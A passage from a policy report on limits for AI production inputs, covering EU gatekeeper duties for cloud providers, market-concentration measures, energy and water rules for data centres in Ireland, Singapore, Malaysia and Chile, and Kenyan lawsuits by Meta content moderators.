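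*Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that Amazon would challenge the decision in court and that Microsoft criticised regulators for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power. Microsoft has a point, since Kirkwood gives worldwide market shares of about 28 percent for AWS, 21 percent for Azure and 14 percent for Google Cloud, which puts Google about as far behind Microsoft as Microsoft is behind Amazon. When the investigations opened, a Commission spokesman explained in Agence Europe's *Cloud sector could soon be subject to strictest DMA obligations* that Google was "playing a less important role for now". That may well be true in Europe, but a company of Google's size can't tell from the statement how much it may grow before the Commission acts against it too. *Levelling the playing field for cloud services*, by the Open Markets Institute,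 which campaigns against monopolies, also calls for an investigation of Google Cloud.

The numerical thresholds give companies clear warning, but they missed the two largest cloud providers in Europe. The broader criteria covered both, but applying them took a year's work, and nobody has set a numerical cutoff that separates the second-largest provider from the third.

### Duties without a limit on market power

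Crossing the gatekeeper threshold brings duties, but it doesn't require Amazon or Microsoft to shrink, sell anything or stop growing. In terms of baselines and redlines, the threshold triggers baselines for companies that have become powerful. Under this approach, their power is acceptable as long as they follow the rules.

Some of the duties could matter a good deal to an AI developer. Kirkwood points to Article 6(6), which stops a gatekeeper from restricting customers' ability to switch between software services on its platform, and to Article 6(9), which requires it to let users move their data continuously and in real time. A start-up that had stored its training data with AWS could use Article 6(9) to train its next model elsewhere. But legislators wrote few of the other duties with cloud computing in mind. The third investigation should establish what is missing, and the DMA gives the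 Commission 18 months to report, until mid-May 2027. Amazon and Microsoft must comply about three weeks later, so they may be implementing the existing duties just as the Commission proposes new ones.

The Commission can adjust the existing duties by itself, for instance by extending a duty that covers only certain services so that it also covers cloud computing. One ground for doing so is a practice that denies other operators "the same access to a key input as the gatekeeper". This could include a cloud company reserving scarce processors for its own AI models and making rival developers wait. A new duty to share computing power would probably need legislation.

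The DMA is far more developed than the New Delhi brief on most of the six parts of a working redline. It has a condition (markets that new firms can enter), indicators, thresholds, and the Commission as monitor and enforcer. Its penalties are also substantial, with maximum fines of 10 percent of a company's annual revenue for a first violation and 20 percent for repeat offences, according to Computer Weekly. But the fines are for breaching a gatekeeper's duties, and a gatekeeper that complies can keep whatever market share it has.

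Article 18 comes closest to a limit on market structure. If the Commission issues three non-compliance decisions against a gatekeeper within eight years, the law treats the violations as systematic. If the company has also kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can order structural remedies, which could include selling part of the business, or temporarily ban acquisitions in the affected services. Decisions about any of the company's core platform services count towards the three, so a Microsoft violation outside cloud computing could contribute. Because Article 18 requires repeated violations, these measures would not apply to a company that had 90 percent of the market but complied with the law.

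A true structural redline would have to forbid the market share itself, which legislators understandably avoid. If no cloud provider could hold more than 30 percent of the world market, AWS would be two points from the limit. It could stay below the limit by turning customers away or raising prices until some left, but either would hurt the people the limit is supposed to help. The alternative is to break up a company for attracting too many customers. Courts and legislators might accept that in an extreme case, but they would want much better evidence of harm than market share.

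### Adding up squared market shares

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which Akimitsu used to compare the stages of AI production, describes a whole market instead of one company. It is the sum of the firms' squared market shares. For five firms with shares of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 percent, it comes to 1,600 + 900 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 2,850. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader accounts for more than half of the index with 40 percent of the sales. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, in this case about three and a half.

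If the firms with 15 and 5 percent merge, the new firm has 20 percent, and the index rises to 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares, here 2 × 15 × 5 = 150.

The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Merger Guidelines* (2023) presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the index above 1,800, the line for a highly concentrated market, and raises it by more than 100. The companies can try to rebut that presumption. The example exceeds both thresholds. Linklaters' *Out Over Their Skis*, a law firm's commentary on the draft guidelines, notes that the agencies had previously drawn the line at 2,500. MLex's *US FTC Chairman Ferguson announces 2023 federal merger guidelines will remain* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman of the Federal Trade Commission under President Trump, has since confirmed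 that the 2023 guidelines remain in force.

Lawyers and officials disagree about the lower threshold. ION Analytics reported a warning that it could catch mergers that reduce six equal firms to five, which the agencies had rarely challenged outside the energy sector. Such a merger raises the index from about 1,667 to 2,222, between the old and new thresholds. A Justice Department official called the change "conservative" and said research would arguably support even stricter thresholds. The agencies chose both round numbers by judgement, much as a legislature would have to choose a figure for a redline on AI inputs.

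Unlike the DMA's figures, the US threshold can lead to a prohibition, because a court can block the merger. But the prohibition applies only to mergers. Suppose the firm with 5 percent goes bankrupt and all its customers move to the leader. The index rises by 400, from 2,850 to 3,250, which is far more than the merger would have raised it. The guidelines don't cover this increase because no firms merged. The index also measures the whole market, so a law that forbade scores above 1,800 would have to specify which company must act when the market exceeds that score.

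### Exclusive deals and minority stakes

The index also treats firms as separate until they merge, but companies can gain influence over one another without merging, and AI companies often do. Shobhit S. and Sanjay give the example of Microsoft, which invested over $13 billion in OpenAI for a significant stake and access to its models, and was until recently OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. An exclusive contract with a large customer increases the provider's sales and therefore its share of the cloud market. But the index counts those sales the same way whether or not the customer is free to leave, and it doesn't reflect that rival clouds had no chance to compete for them.

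Minority stakes are even harder to count. Suppose the leader in the five-firm market buys a fifth of the second-largest firm. It now has less reason to undercut that rival, because it earns part of the rival's profits, but the index stays at 2,850. A regulator could treat the stake as a partial merger, but would have to decide how much weight to give it. A 20% stake gives the leader much more influence if it comes with a board seat and a veto over new suppliers.

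The DMA has a similar gap. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned acquisitions of digital businesses, including small ones, but the duty covers mergers and purchases of control, and probably not exclusive supply contracts or stakes that fall short of control. Limits on such deals would need a different indicator, such as a public register of large computing contracts and shareholdings between cloud providers, chip makers and model developers. The brief's redline against exclusive control over critical inputs would be very difficult to apply without such an indicator.

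### How concentrated the inputs are

The three shares that Kirkwood reports for cloud computing contribute 784 + 441 + 196 = 1,421 points to the index. If no other provider has more than 5 percent, the remaining 37 percent of the market adds at most 179 points, for a total of at most 1,600. The world cloud market would then be below the US threshold for high concentration, even though the Commission found that its two leaders have an entrenched position. If the Commission is right, the problem in cloud computing is less the distribution of market shares than the difficulty of leaving a provider, which the index doesn't measure.

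These shares are limited evidence about AI because they cover cloud services as a whole, including email storage and ordinary websites. A provider with a modest share could still dominate the supply of AI processors for rent. The shares also leave out computing power that companies build for their own use. If a developer moved all its training from Azure to its own data centre, Microsoft's share would fall and the market would look more competitive, although nobody else would have gained access to any processors. For Europe, Kirkwood reports that major US providers held 65 percent of the market in 2024 and European providers 15 percent. Those figures show dependence on foreign companies, but calculating the index requires each firm's share.

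Evidence on AI computing power itself is weaker. The claim that a handful of US and Chinese companies hold over 90 percent of data-centre capacity comes from a campaign statement by the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, and that share is compatible with very different levels of concentration. Five equal companies that together held 90 percent would contribute 1,620 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. If one held 70 percent and the other four held 5 percent each, they would contribute 5,000. For chips, Shobhit S. and Sanjay describe Nvidia as controlling the specialised processors used for AI but give no market share. They also report that private employers now have more than two-thirds of AI researchers, compared with under half in 2001. That shows a shift away from universities, but not how researchers are distributed among companies.

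Akimitsu's score of nearly 9,800 for gallium needs a different sort of caution because it is based on countries' shares, so even a market with many competing refineries could score that high if they were all in one country. The number of firms matters more to a buyer worried about prices, while a government worried about export bans should count countries. A threshold for "concentration" in AI inputs would have to specify whether it applies to firms or countries, and the two measures could support opposite policies. For example, merging several small refineries outside the dominant country into one strong competitor might make the supply more secure while reducing the number of firms.

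### Are large AI companies a problem?

US courts have changed their view of why market concentration is harmful. *Merger Law* (Hovenkamp, 2026) describes how economists of the early 1960s associated concentration with higher prices, stagnation and firms that followed their leader's pricing. In *Brown Shoe* (1962), however, the Supreme Court considered it harmful that a larger firm could charge lower prices and injure small rivals. The Court later rejected that view, and merger law now protects buyers against higher prices. Under this approach, a huge cloud company that makes computing cheaper benefits customers, even if smaller providers close.

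There is a reasonable case that scale makes AI providers more efficient. Data centres and chips have high fixed costs, which a large provider can spread over more customers. A big training run also needs many processors working together, and four clusters a quarter of the size can't easily replace one large cluster. Amazon argues that gatekeeper designation itself does damage, as reported in ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’*. Amazon has an obvious interest in making that prediction, but EU regulators have also become more sympathetic to size. Law360's *EU Merger Overhaul Gives New Weight To Deal Efficiencies*, by lawyers at Slaughter and May, finds that the Commission's draft merger guidelines make efficiencies "a central pillar" of the assessment.

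Defenders of the large companies can also argue that AI markets are contestable, meaning that new firms can enter easily enough to make even two or three incumbents keep prices low and quality high. The best evidence is at the level of models, where usage scores only about 1,150 on Akimitsu's measure and IBM reported building one of its smaller models for about $10 million. Exclusive arrangements can also end, as Microsoft's did with OpenAI. Even Microsoft's complaint about Google supports the argument, since the rapid rise of a third provider suggests that the first two are less secure than the Commission believes.

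But competition between models is weak evidence of competition in the inputs. A start-up with a good new model may still have to rent processors from a company that sells a competing one, and Shobhit S. and Sanjay argue that national efforts to promote local AI firms leave those firms dependent in this way. Google was already one of the richest companies in the world, so its success as a challenger doesn't show that a newcomer could do the same. AWS and Azure have also been at the top for two decades, which suggests that their position isn't easy to contest.

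Much of this disagreement is about what competition policy is for. Rivalry among three very large companies might keep computing prices low and still leave a university in Nairobi with no say over which chips it can use or whether its contract continues next year. Someone who judges markets by price would see no problem, but the university's position is a problem under the brief's baseline, which concerns who can take part in developing AI. That concern is legitimate, but market shares are a poor measure of participation. A direct indicator, such as the price and waiting time that public researchers face for a given amount of computing, would be better.

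The new cloud duties should provide some evidence on the narrower dispute about contestability. If customers stay with AWS and Azure because of technical obstacles, more of them should move once the duties apply in June 2027. If hardly anyone moves, it could be because the two companies offer a better service, or because no rival can match their investment. In the second case, rules that make it easier to leave won't help much, because customers will have no better alternative.

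## Energy and water limits on data centres

Governments have come closer to working redlines on energy and water than on any other condition of AI production, partly because both are easy to meter. Cloud customers are hard to count, but a utility can measure how much electricity a data centre used last month, and a grid company can refuse to connect a building it doesn't have the power to supply. Energy and water limits generally apply to all data centres, whether they train AI models or store bank records.

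### Ratios and ceilings

EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025), a fact sheet from Singapore's Economic Development Board, defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as the total energy a data centre uses in a year divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. The rest of the energy goes mainly to cooling and to losses in electrical equipment, and a perfect score is 1. Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the litres of water a site uses per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. Lower values are better for both ratios.

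Neither ratio limits the total energy or water a site uses. A data centre with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing load and a PUE of 1.2 draws 120 MW. If its owner expands it to 300 MW of computing and improves the PUE to 1.1, it draws 330 MW, nearly three times as much. Water use can also rise as efficiency improves. At 1 litre per kilowatt-hour, 100 MW of constant computing uses 2.4 million litres a day. At 0.6 litres per kilowatt-hour, 300 MW uses 4.3 million litres a day, 80 percent more.

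An operator can also improve one ratio at the expense of the other. Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity, so it lowers the PUE and raises the WUE, while dry cooling does the reverse. A rule that covers only PUE may therefore lead operators in hot, dry regions to use more water.

PUE can worsen even when a site uses less power. Suppose the 100 MW site, with its 20 MW of overhead, gets new chips that do the same work on 60 MW, and the overhead falls only to 18 MW. Total demand drops from 120 MW to 78 MW, but the PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.3 because overhead is now a larger share of the total.

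The load at which PUE is measured also matters. Singapore sets its PUE requirement at full computing load, but data centres often run well below that. EdgeProp's *Data centres consume only about half declared power capacity* reports a government finding that this is the case in neighbouring Malaysia. Some overhead is fixed, so a centre with 100 MW of computing and 25 MW of overhead at full load might still need 20 MW of overhead at half load. Its PUE would then rise from 1.25 at full load to 1.4 at half load.

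### Ireland's grid connections

Data centres used 5 percent of Ireland's electricity in 2015 and 22 percent in 2024, according to the energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). CRU's *Electricity & Gas* attributes 85 percent of the growth in national demand between 2015 and 2023 to data centres. That growth threatened the supply to other customers, and the CRU responded by controlling who could connect to the grid.

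In November 2021 the CRU told the two system operators, EirGrid and ESB Networks, to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. The operators had to consider the centre's location, whether it would bring its own generation, and whether it could cut demand on request. The direction set no maximum number of megawatts. The CRU considered a moratorium inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a commentary by the law firm William Fry, describes the result as a de facto moratorium. Both descriptions can be accurate, because developers had no set limit to plan around and a system operator worried about blackouts had good reason to refuse them.

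The CRU replaced the direction in December 2025 with a policy that specifies what a developer must provide. O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, call it a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. The requirements depend on a site's maximum import capacity, the most power it may draw from the grid, measured in megavolt-amperes (MVA). For a data centre, one MVA is roughly one megawatt. Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025) sets out three size categories.

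| Maximum import capacity | Generation the developer must provide | New renewable electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | None | None |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | Its own generating unit, matching the full import capacity | At least 80 percent of annual demand |
| 10 MVA and above | Generation or storage on site or electrically close, with a separate grid connection and meter, matching the full import capacity | At least 80 percent of annual demand |

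For the largest sites, the generation or storage must be dispatchable, meaning someone can turn it on when the system needs it. That favours gas turbines and batteries over wind farms. The policy also counts each unit at less than its nominal size to allow for breakdowns. If the discount were 20 percent, a 100 MW data centre would need 125 MW of generators.

A large data centre may not operate at its full import capacity until the matching generation is running. If that generation later proves unreliable, the system operators will reduce how much power the centre may draw. Enforcement is unusually direct because nobody has to prove intent or go to court first. The penalty is also proportionate, since a centre that delivers half its generation can still run at a reduced level. In return, a centre that meets the requirements is exempt from compulsory cuts in demand during a shortage.

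The renewable requirement is slower to take effect. A site drawing a constant 100 MW uses 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, so its owner must support about 700 GWh of new Irish renewable generation. That would take roughly 270 MW of wind turbines if they average 30 percent of their maximum output. The CRU excludes projects that already have contracts under state support schemes, so developers can't simply claim an existing wind farm as new. But they have six years from the day the site first receives power to meet the requirement, and they need to match only the annual total, so a centre can run on gas through a windless January and make up the difference in March.

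None of this caps the sector's total demand. Based on contracts that data centres already hold, EirGrid forecasts that their consumption will rise from 9.4 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or 31 percent of national demand. A limit on new connections can't stop that growth, because stopping it would require taking back capacity that companies have already paid for.

There is also little sign that the restrictions drove developers away for good. Arthur Cox reports that early feedback from a market survey by the electricity and gas operators suggested potential for another 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre demand. Irish data centres drew an average of only about 1.1 gigawatts in 2025, judging by their annual consumption. Survey answers don't commit companies to building, so many of these projects may never go ahead, and some companies may have built in other countries while they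 waited. But the figure suggests that the restrictions left much demand unmet.

### Singapore's pause and its tenders

Singapore controlled data centres through its scarce land. In 2019 the government told the industry that it would temporarily stop releasing state land for data centres and stop their development on existing state land. The Ministry of Trade and Industry gave the figures behind the decision in a parliamentary reply, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021). Over five years, officials had approved 14 data centres on industrial state land, with 768 MW of computing capacity, compared with 12, with 307 MW, in the previous five.

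The ministry cited the sector's heavy use of water and electricity but did not name a threshold that the sector had crossed. Data centres used around 7 percent of Singapore's electricity in 2020, according to an analyst in ITPro's *Why Singapore stopped building data centres*. Ireland's share in 2024 was about three times as high, yet Ireland never formally declared a pause. Singapore probably paused at a lower share because it has little room for new power stations and wind or solar farms.

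The government lifted the pause in 2022 and began rationing new capacity through competitive tenders. Companies bid for a fixed number of megawatts, and two agencies, the Economic Development Board and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), choose the winners. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) gives the conditions for the first round, and the Economic Development Board's fact sheet gives those for the second.

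| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | July 2022 | December 2025 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| PUE at full load | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | A plan, with no minimum share | At least 50 percent |

If both awards refer to computing load, the first round allowed at most 104 MW of total demand and the second allows 250 MW, so the round with the stricter ratio permits more than twice as much power. The number of megawatts on offer sets the limit on total demand.

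Competition for those megawatts gives the agencies considerable leverage. Xinhua's *Singapore allocates 200MW data center capacity to 4 operators* (2026) reports that they received more than 20 proposals for the second round, and that all four winners promised to exceed the 50 percent minimum for green energy. *Singapore approves 200MW data centre expansion with green energy* (Koh, 2026) reports that the winners received 50 MW each and that eligible sources include biomethane and low-carbon hydrogen. The agencies also score bids on their benefits to the economy, so the greenest proposal does not necessarily win. Under a separate scheme, the government can approve investments of exceptional strategic value outside the tender.

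In October 2026, Parliament turned this approach into law. Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* that data centres with at least 3 MW of computing load will need a licence and must meet a PUE limit that officials have yet to set. IMDA can fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their turnover in Singapore. According to Eco-Business' *Singapore sets Southeast Asia's first binding data centre rules*, the law also makes operators' clean-energy pledges binding. This closes a gap in the tender process, where a bidder could win by promising to use a lot of hydrogen and then find it too expensive.

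Singapore still has no ceiling on the sector. The digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told Parliament in March that there was no "pre-determined upper limit" and that the government works within its resource constraints and climate commitments. Capacity seems to have grown substantially despite the pause. In *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), the trade ministry put capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021, and in February 2026 MDDI put it above 1,400 MW. The two figures may not be comparable, because the earlier one covers computing equipment and MDDI describes the later one only as "total data centre capacity". If the later figure includes cooling, a PUE of 1.4 would account for the whole difference. If the increase is real, projects approved before 2019 probably explain much of it, since the first tender added only 80 MW.

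### Across the strait in Johor

The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a narrow strait from Singapore and has more land, which makes it an obvious destination for projects that Singapore's limits kept out. It isn't clear how much of Johor's growth those limits caused, since cheaper land and rising demand for AI would probably have attracted some data centres anyway.

A developer can train a model far from its users, because a few extra milliseconds of delay make no difference to a run that lasts weeks. But a bank that checks card payments needs computers nearby, and Equinix's managing director in Singapore told Koh that many cloud and AI tasks require infrastructure close to businesses. A limit in one small country is therefore likely to push out AI training first.

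Johor then had to set its own limits, mainly on water. In November 2026 the state said it had approved about 21.3 million litres a day for its 19 operating data centres, or 1.05 percent of its average output of treated water (Berita Harian, *Johor hadkan bekalan air pusat data pada 1.05 peratus*, 2026). The applicants had asked for 73.1 million litres, so officials granted 29 percent of that (EconoTimes, *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output*, 2026). Since April 2024, a committee of 20 agencies has reviewed each project's water and electricity needs before developers can apply for planning permission.

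The 1.05 percent figure is of limited use because it compares the amount of water the centres are allowed to take, rather than what they use, with the whole state's output. An earlier government figure, reported by EdgeProp, put their actual use in Johor at 9.07 million litres a day. All 19 centres get their water from two treatment plants on one river, the Sungai Johor. State officials cited this fact to rebut claims that data centres were emptying six local dams, and blamed drought and El Niño instead. The rebuttal is reasonable for the dams, but it also means that the centres' demand should be compared with the flow of the Sungai Johor in a dry month.

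Other parts of Malaysia may be less careful. *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (Alhadjri, 2026) reports a minister's warning to Parliament that officials sometimes approve projects without considering the available water. Demand will grow, as only 55 of the country's 117 approved data centres were operating in November (Tan, 2026, *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*). *Malaysia data centre boom enters 'reset mode' as resource, funding realities bite* (Gupta, 2026) reports a projection that data centres will use nearly 31 percent of Malaysia's available energy capacity by 2035. That is close to the share forecast for Ireland a year earlier, though the Irish figure is a share of demand rather than capacity. The Malaysian projection could be too high if data centres continue to use only half the power they declare.

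### The Cerrillos ruling in Chile

In 2020, Google received an environmental permit for a data centre in Cerrillos, part of greater Santiago, Chile, that would use groundwater for cooling. The municipality challenged the permit, and in February 2024 the Second Environmental Court partly revoked it because the authorities had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. Shobhit S. and Sanjay date the decision to September 2024, but they also cite a news report from February that Google had partly lost the permit.

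The court considered whether officials had compared the project's water use with the supply likely to be available in future. It set no maximum number of litres. Suppose an aquifer gains 100 units of water a year, existing users take 90, and a data centre would use 8. The aquifer can sustain the project at that rate, but if a drier climate reduces the annual gain to 85, it will be losing water even before the data centre opens. Officials who relied only on past rainfall would miss this shortfall and approve the project.

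The Cerrillos ruling therefore concerned a missing procedure rather than an exceeded limit. Officials had to reopen the assessment, and a project that passed the new one could still have gone ahead. In September 2024 Google announced that it would start again with an air-cooled design, so the immediate result was a redesign rather than a move abroad. Air cooling largely removes the local objection about water, but it usually needs more electricity, which shifts some of the burden from the aquifer to the power grid.

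The Chilean approach is practical for countries without good data, because a court can see that a study omitted climate change even if nobody knows the aquifer's exact safe yield. Its weakness is that the ruling can come late. Google lost part of its permit about four years after receiving it, and a company with less money or patience might have finished the building by then. Ordering a company to stop pumping water for a half-finished project is much harder than refusing permission at the start.

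### Moratoria in Thailand and the United States

Some governments have stopped approving data centres while they write rules. Thailand put 49 projects on hold in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *Thailand puts 49 data centres on hold over resource strain, community impact* (2026), and plans uniform oversight of existing and new centres. In Singapore, Members of Parliament asked whether stricter rules would send investment to regional rivals. During the October debate, the minister cited the Thai freeze as evidence that other countries face the same pressures. The freeze also suggests that at least one rival was becoming stricter.

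American moratoria often come from cities and counties, which control land use. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August 2025 after residents objected to a large proposed data centre. In April 2026, Maine's legislature voted to block new data centres of 20 MW or more statewide until November 2027. Governor Janet Mills vetoed the bill, objecting that it did not exempt a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay. The veto shows how hard it can be to enact a general limit when it would block a specific project that promises jobs, especially in a town that has lost its main employer.

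A moratorium is easy to enforce because officials only need to stop issuing permits, but it is imprecise. A 20 MW threshold encourages developers to apply for 19 MW, and a pause with a fixed end date may expire before the wells have recovered. A county's moratorium may also protect little beyond its own land. A developer who moves ten miles away may still use the same power grid and perhaps the same aquifer.

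Moratoriums are most useful when officials need time to gather information or write permanent rules. Singapore used its three-year moratorium to design a tender. Without such a plan, a moratorium mainly delays the same decisions, and developers may rush to file applications before it starts.

### What operators and developers must report

Europe has the most extensive reporting system for data centres. Under the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report their energy and water use each year. An accompanying regulation requires the data used to calculate power usage effectiveness (PUE), water usage effectiveness (WUE), and ratios for renewable energy and the reuse of waste heat. The figures go into a European database, where totals for each country and the EU are public but figures for individual sites are confidential.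 Officials can use the totals to track whether data centres are becoming more efficient overall, but residents can't use the database to find out how much water a nearby site uses.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document each model's energy consumption and give the documentation to the authorities on request. A provider that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the amount of computing it used. Providers don't have to publish the figure, and the requirement doesn't cover water. Some open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

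One of these two systems covers buildings and the other covers models, and neither shows which buildings served which model. Shobhit S. and Sanjay similarly complain that company reports can't be used to attribute energy or water use to particular AI systems and don't separate AI infrastructure from the rest of the business.

An example shows why company totals help so little. Suppose a data centre's meter records 500 GWh in a year. One customer's computing uses 40 GWh to train a model, 60 GWh for the experiments leading up to it and 100 GWh to answer users' questions. Other customers account for the rest. If the PUE is 1.25, training the model took 50 GWh including cooling, training and experiments together took 125 GWh, and all three activities took 250 GWh. Each figure is a defensible answer to how much energy the model used, but the meter records only the data centre's total.

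The customer knows how long it ran each job, and the data-centre operator knows how much power the building used, so neither can calculate a model's energy use alone. If the experiments for that model also contributed to two others, the customer must decide how to divide their energy use among the three. The same computation may also evaporate a great deal of water in August and almost none in January. A developer that spreads its work over ten sites would need a separate figure for each.

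These calculations are feasible if companies agree on what to include. IBM and Writer, for instance, have published energy and water figures for their final training runs. But limiting an AI system is harder than limiting a building, because it requires an accounting standard and the cooperation of at least two companies rather than just a meter. This is probably why Ireland, Singapore and Johor all regulate sites. The New Delhi brief calls for ecological limits on AI "systems or infrastructures", and limits on infrastructures would be much easier to carry out.

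### Caps, permits and clean supply

The best argument for a cap, such as the absolute limits that Shobhit S. and Sanjay want, is that officials can miss cumulative effects when they grant permits one at a time. If a river can safely supply 100 million litres a day to industry and twenty data centres each need 6 million, each application looks modest, but the total is 120 million. An official who judges each project alone could approve all twenty without making an obvious mistake.

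Permits can handle this if somebody keeps a running total, as Johor's committee appears to do. They also let officials consider matters that a cap doesn't cover, such as whether a centre will use recycled wastewater or shut down its cooling towers in a drought. But permits depend heavily on the officials who issue them. An official under pressure to attract investment can always find one more project acceptable, and the Malaysian minister's warning suggests that some do.

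A cap set as a share of national electricity demand rises as demand grows. A 25 percent cap would allow data centres 10 TWh in a country that uses 40 TWh. If households then buy electric cars and heat pumps and demand rises to 60 TWh, the cap rises to 15 TWh, just as the grid comes under more strain. A cap fixed in terawatt-hours avoids this problem but would need revision whenever the country built more power stations.

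Opponents of energy caps argue that the source of electricity matters more than the amount. If a developer pays for enough new wind and solar power to supply its data centre, a cap that blocks the project also blocks that new supply. If the project moves to a dirtier grid in another country, the cap may increase global emissions even as the country that imposed it reports lower ones. A 100 MW centre that runs constantly causes about 350,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on a grid emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and about 526,000 tonnes on a grid emitting 0.6.

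This is a strong argument about climate change if the clean supply is new and arrives on time. Ireland's policy largely meets the first condition, but its six-year allowance could leave a centre on fossil power for a substantial part of its life. Good wind sites, transmission lines and construction crews are also limited, so a wind farm that serves a data centre may take the place of one that would have replaced a coal plant. Clean supply also doesn't protect aquifers, since a data centre with evaporative cooling can dry out its neighbours' wells as quickly on solar power as on coal.

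A hard limit seems better suited to water than to electricity. Local physical conditions determine a basin's safe yield, even if it is uncertain, and a company can't relieve a shortage there by paying for water in another region. Electricity can be transmitted between regions, and developers can add to the supply, so conditions like Ireland's make more sense than a permanent ceiling. A grid still has firm limits in any given year, which is a good reason to ration connections until new capacity is available.

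Singapore's tender combines the two approaches. The government fixes the number of megawatts and lets companies compete on how well they would use them. This works partly because the government received more than 20 proposals for capacity that went to four operators. A government that struggles to attract even one data centre has far less power to set conditions, and the developer may have an offer with looser conditions from a neighbouring country.

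## Labour conditions of data workers

A company can't easily move a data centre, but it can move data work by signing a contract with another supplier. Meta changed suppliers in Nairobi after a content moderator sued in 2022 over pay and mental health. The Kenyan courts have spent much of the time since then on whether moderators can sue Meta in Kenya.

### The moderation centre in Nairobi

In February 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, announced its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa. It opened the centre with Sama, a Californian contractor, according to *Kenya*, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's summary of the litigation. Sama's moderators reviewed posts that might break Facebook's rules, including videos of murder, rape and child abuse. In *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, Muthoni (2026) reports one moderator's statement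 that nobody warned him about such content at his interview. He says that on his first day he watched a video of militants killing five bound men, and that he stayed because he didn't want to lose the job.

Daniel Motaung, a South African moderator, led more than 100 colleagues in an attempt to organise in 2019, and Sama fired him. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, alleging that misleading job advertisements amounted to forced labour and that bringing disadvantaged workers to Nairobi under false pretences amounted to human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

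The centre closed soon afterwards. Nothias writes in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* that Meta decided to end the operation in January 2023, with the loss of more than 200 jobs. Meta gave the contract to Majorel, a Luxembourg-based company with an office in Nairobi. In March a group of dismissed moderators, which later grew to about 185, sued Meta, Sama and Majorel. They claim that the redundancies were a punishment for organising and that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone from Sama.

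### Pay and health

TIME magazine reported in 2022 that pay at Sama was as low as $1.50 an hour, according to MediaWell. The dismissed moderators put it at about $2.20 and say that moderators elsewhere earn $18 to $20, according to The Standard's *Kenyans working for Facebook paid far less than others, court told*. Their figures are claims in a lawsuit and don't adjust for the lower cost of living in Nairobi. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, had defended the company's wages by arguing against paying much more than local rates.

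The health evidence comes mainly from Ian Kanyanya, a psychiatrist who examined 140 of the petitioners. Many still had signs of post-traumatic stress disorder and major depression about a year after they stopped moderating, according to News Central's *Former Facebook Moderators in Kenya Sue Over Mental Health*. In the petition, moderators describe insomnia, hallucinations, panic attacks and flashbacks to particular posts (The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*).

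A clinical examination is much better evidence than a questionnaire, and 140 people are about three-quarters of the group. But people who feel injured are more likely to join a lawsuit, so the findings don't measure how common these illnesses were among all of Sama's moderators. Losing their jobs could also have contributed to some of the symptoms. To isolate the effects of the work, a researcher would need to examine moderators when they were hired and again later, and compare them with similar workers who didn't see the videos. An employer could collect that evidence much more easily than a court.

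The companies deny the claims. Meta says it did not employ the moderators, and all three say mental health professionals were available at work. The moderators complain that their medical cover was only about 50,000 Kenyan shillings (roughly $390), or 75,000 for some.

### Whether Kenyan courts can hear the cases

Most of the rulings so far have been procedural.

| Date | Step in the two labour cases |
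|---|---|
| February 2023 | The labour court refuses to remove Meta from Motaung's case. |
| April 2023 | The same court finds that it can hear the dismissed moderators' case against Meta. |
| June 2023 | In an interim ruling, a judge calls Meta the "principal" employer and orders psychiatric care for the moderators. |
| October 2023 | Settlement talks collapse. |
| December 2023 | The court declines to hold Meta in contempt. |
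| September 2024 | The Court of Appeal dismisses Meta's appeals in both cases. |
| February 2026 | The labour court postpones rulings in both cases. |
| April 2026 | The court refuses to dismiss Motaung's amended petition. |

Meta argued that it is registered in the United States and Ireland, does no business in Kenya and is not subject to Kenya's constitution. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook has millions of Kenyan users, earns revenue from them and pays Kenya's digital service tax. She also said the alleged violations happened in Nairobi, so applying Kenyan law to them would not extend it abroad.

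The appeal judgment, Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), was a clear but narrow victory for the moderators. The judges declined to decide whether Meta operated in Kenya or employed the moderators, holding that these were disputed facts that needed a full hearing. DW's *Kenya* reports the description of Meta as the "principal" employer, which campaigners regard as their most important win. That description comes from an interim ruling, so it could still be rejected at trial.

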